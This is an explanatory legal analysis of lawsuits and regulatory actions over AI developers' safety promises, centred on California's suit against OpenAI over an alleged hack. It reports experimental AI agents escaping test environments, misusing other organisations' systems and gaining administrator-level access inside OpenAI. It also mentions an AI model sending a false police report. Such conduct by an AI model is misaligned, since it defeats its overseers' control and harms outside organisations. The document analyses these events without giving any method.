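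In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Those statements concerned how the company operated rather than how its shoes performed, and a developer's claims about how it tests its models are broadly similar.

The wording of a promise matters a great deal. The examples in this table are invented.

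| Statement | How exposed is the company? |
|---|---|
| "Our test environment has no connection to the internet" | Very, because it is a specific claim about the present that evidence can disprove |
| "We will have outsiders test every new model" | Less. A company that meant it and later failed has not necessarily deceived anyone, but one that never intended to do it has |
| "We aim to be leaders in safety" | Hardly at all, because it is too vague to be false |

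A company takes on more legal risk if it goes on advertising a promise about its future conduct after it has stopped honoring it. The White House accord's weak wording by itself gives the FTC little basis for a case. A signatory would face much greater legal risk if it told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when it hadn't hired one.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order against the company, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. Seven years later, it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

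### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, in what Reuters describes as the first case any state has filed over the cyberattacks. No court has tested the state's allegations.

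**The legal grounds.** California's 31-page filing, described in the AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which under California law is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The first claim covers OpenAI's conduct as well as its statements, since the state alleges that letting agents into other organisations' systems was itself an unfair or unlawful practice. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

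**The statements.** According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI gave the public assurances about its testing that were misleading.

| What OpenAI allegedly assured the public | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| Experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the hack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources |
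| Its research environments were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments, and didn't follow its own internal policies |

The state's best claim looks like the one about constant oversight, if OpenAI really said its oversight was constant. Such a statement describes what the company does now, and its own records should show who was watching the agents and when. The complaint also alleges that a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that would be hard to reconcile with strict control.

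The claim about removed protections is weaker. Testing a model without its filters isn't misleading unless OpenAI had implied that the filters stayed on. The state would do better to argue that a company that removes one protection has to strengthen the others.

The state may also have to show that these assurances mattered to someone. A person who pays for a chatbot to help with emails has probably never read about OpenAI's test environments, but a business deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its data might have. The complaint says the statements misled both customers and the wider public.

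The state could use OpenAI's warnings against it, as well as its assurances. The complaint cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade to argue that the hack was "entirely foreseeable". After the hack, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could get around technical controls "without proper safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times. The state will presumably read that as an admission that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

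The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by giving thin answers to subpoenas and refusing to give details of every incident. If that's true, the state has relatively little evidence of its own about most of the incidents.

Bonta has described the incidents less precisely than his own complaint, which refers to more than 80 losses of control during testing. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes his office describing it as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK points out that the figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been trivial.

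California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests and develops models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also asks for civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

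The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations by each of two defendants would come to $400,000. But a court might count each misleading message, or each customer who received one, as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A consumer law with a $2,500 fine can therefore cost a company far more than SB 53 can, even though SB 53's fine is 400 times larger.

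OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and hadn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

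The state responds to OpenAI's claim about severity by citing the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which it dates to June. This doesn't really contradict OpenAI, since the Australian breach could be serious and still less severe than a hack that lasted two and a half days. Pusateri's complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem is understandable but a weak defence, because if OpenAI misled people about its testing, it did so whether or not its rivals also lost control of their models. The complaint might matter more when a judge decides what to order, because rules that bind only one developer could put it at a disadvantage without making the others safer.

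Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that the case could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards, or could produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

### Does the case use SB 53?

The state's complaint apparently does not rely directly on SB 53. Neither its title page nor its introduction mentions that law, and the $2,500 penalty the state seeks is the amount set by the Unfair Competition Law.

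This doesn't completely rule out SB 53. A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law, so the state can use that breach as part of an unfair-competition claim. Two obvious candidates would be SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks. The allegation that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies" sounds like a breach of that requirement, but an internal security policy may not be part of the published framework.

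The state had good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 sets a high threshold for incident reports and has no rule on test security, and its only penalty is a fine. But a victory under the older laws might establish very little about SB 53. As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether California can hold a developer to its own safety framework. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex would have tested that question fairly directly, but it had not led to a public case.

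Bonta may also be able to act under a binding agreement with OpenAI. In 2025 he approved the company's corporate restructuring and signed the agreement, which included security commitments such as an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI broke a term of the agreement, the state could perhaps enforce that term without proving that anyone was misled. The title page of the November complaint cites only statutes, not the agreement.

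### The FTC and the other lawsuits

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency is investigating AI developers across the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Detrow and Myrow say the investigation followed the Hugging Face hack, but Axios had reported, more specifically, that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the hack. The investigation was still open in mid-November and could take years. By early December, the FTC had apparently not accused any developer of deception over its safety promises.

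Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the hack. A coalition that includes Pennsylvania wants more transparency from the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, warned about AI systems "released without sufficient safeguards". Consumer law was designed for things companies sell, but the more powerful of the two models had not been released.

It fits ordinary products more easily. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of falsely assuring users that the product was safe, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The people allegedly harmed in that case had heard the assurances, whereas most of the alleged victims in California's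 case were organisations whose systems the agents entered. Those organisations might never have relied on anything OpenAI said, which is probably why California added the nuisance claim.

Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but they must show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks only for a court order. It alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and cites incidents such as a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. No court has ruled on those allegations either.

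### Do these cases encourage companies to promise less?

Companies might try to avoid lawsuits over promises by not making them, or by making them vague. Nike did something similar after the 2002 California ruling, when it stopped publishing its corporate responsibility report until 2005. The public lost some information about Nike's factories, and the ruling didn't require Nike to improve them.

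The nonprofits' lawsuit could also make companies warier of giving warnings. Much of its case is based on what the developers' own leaders have said about the dangers of AI, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A cautious lawyer might advise the next chief executive not to give a number. That would be a loss, because the people building these systems know things about them that nobody else does.

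But companies can't stop disclosing safety information altogether. The state laws require large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries. Securities law also requires Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public, to tell investors about serious risks to its business. In November it warned them that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. Omitting that danger would have been a legal risk. Business customers also ask for assurances before they connect an AI agent to their own systems, and a developer that refused to give any would lose sales.

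A company can also protect itself by being accurate. Saying "We review agents' activity after each test and may miss some misconduct" is much safer than promising constant oversight, and more useful to the reader. If deception law pushes developers from such promises to accurate descriptions like this one, the public gains, even though the companies are promising less. The danger is that developers will instead say only that they take safety seriously.

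SB 53 reduces this danger slightly by excusing statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent exception, so an honest mistake could still be a violation, although a judge can consider the company's intentions when setting the penalty.

If California wins its nuisance claim, a developer that had never promised anything about its test environment could face the same kind of court order after a similar hack. Not making such promises would then protect developers much less, and they would have more reason to spend money on containing their models.
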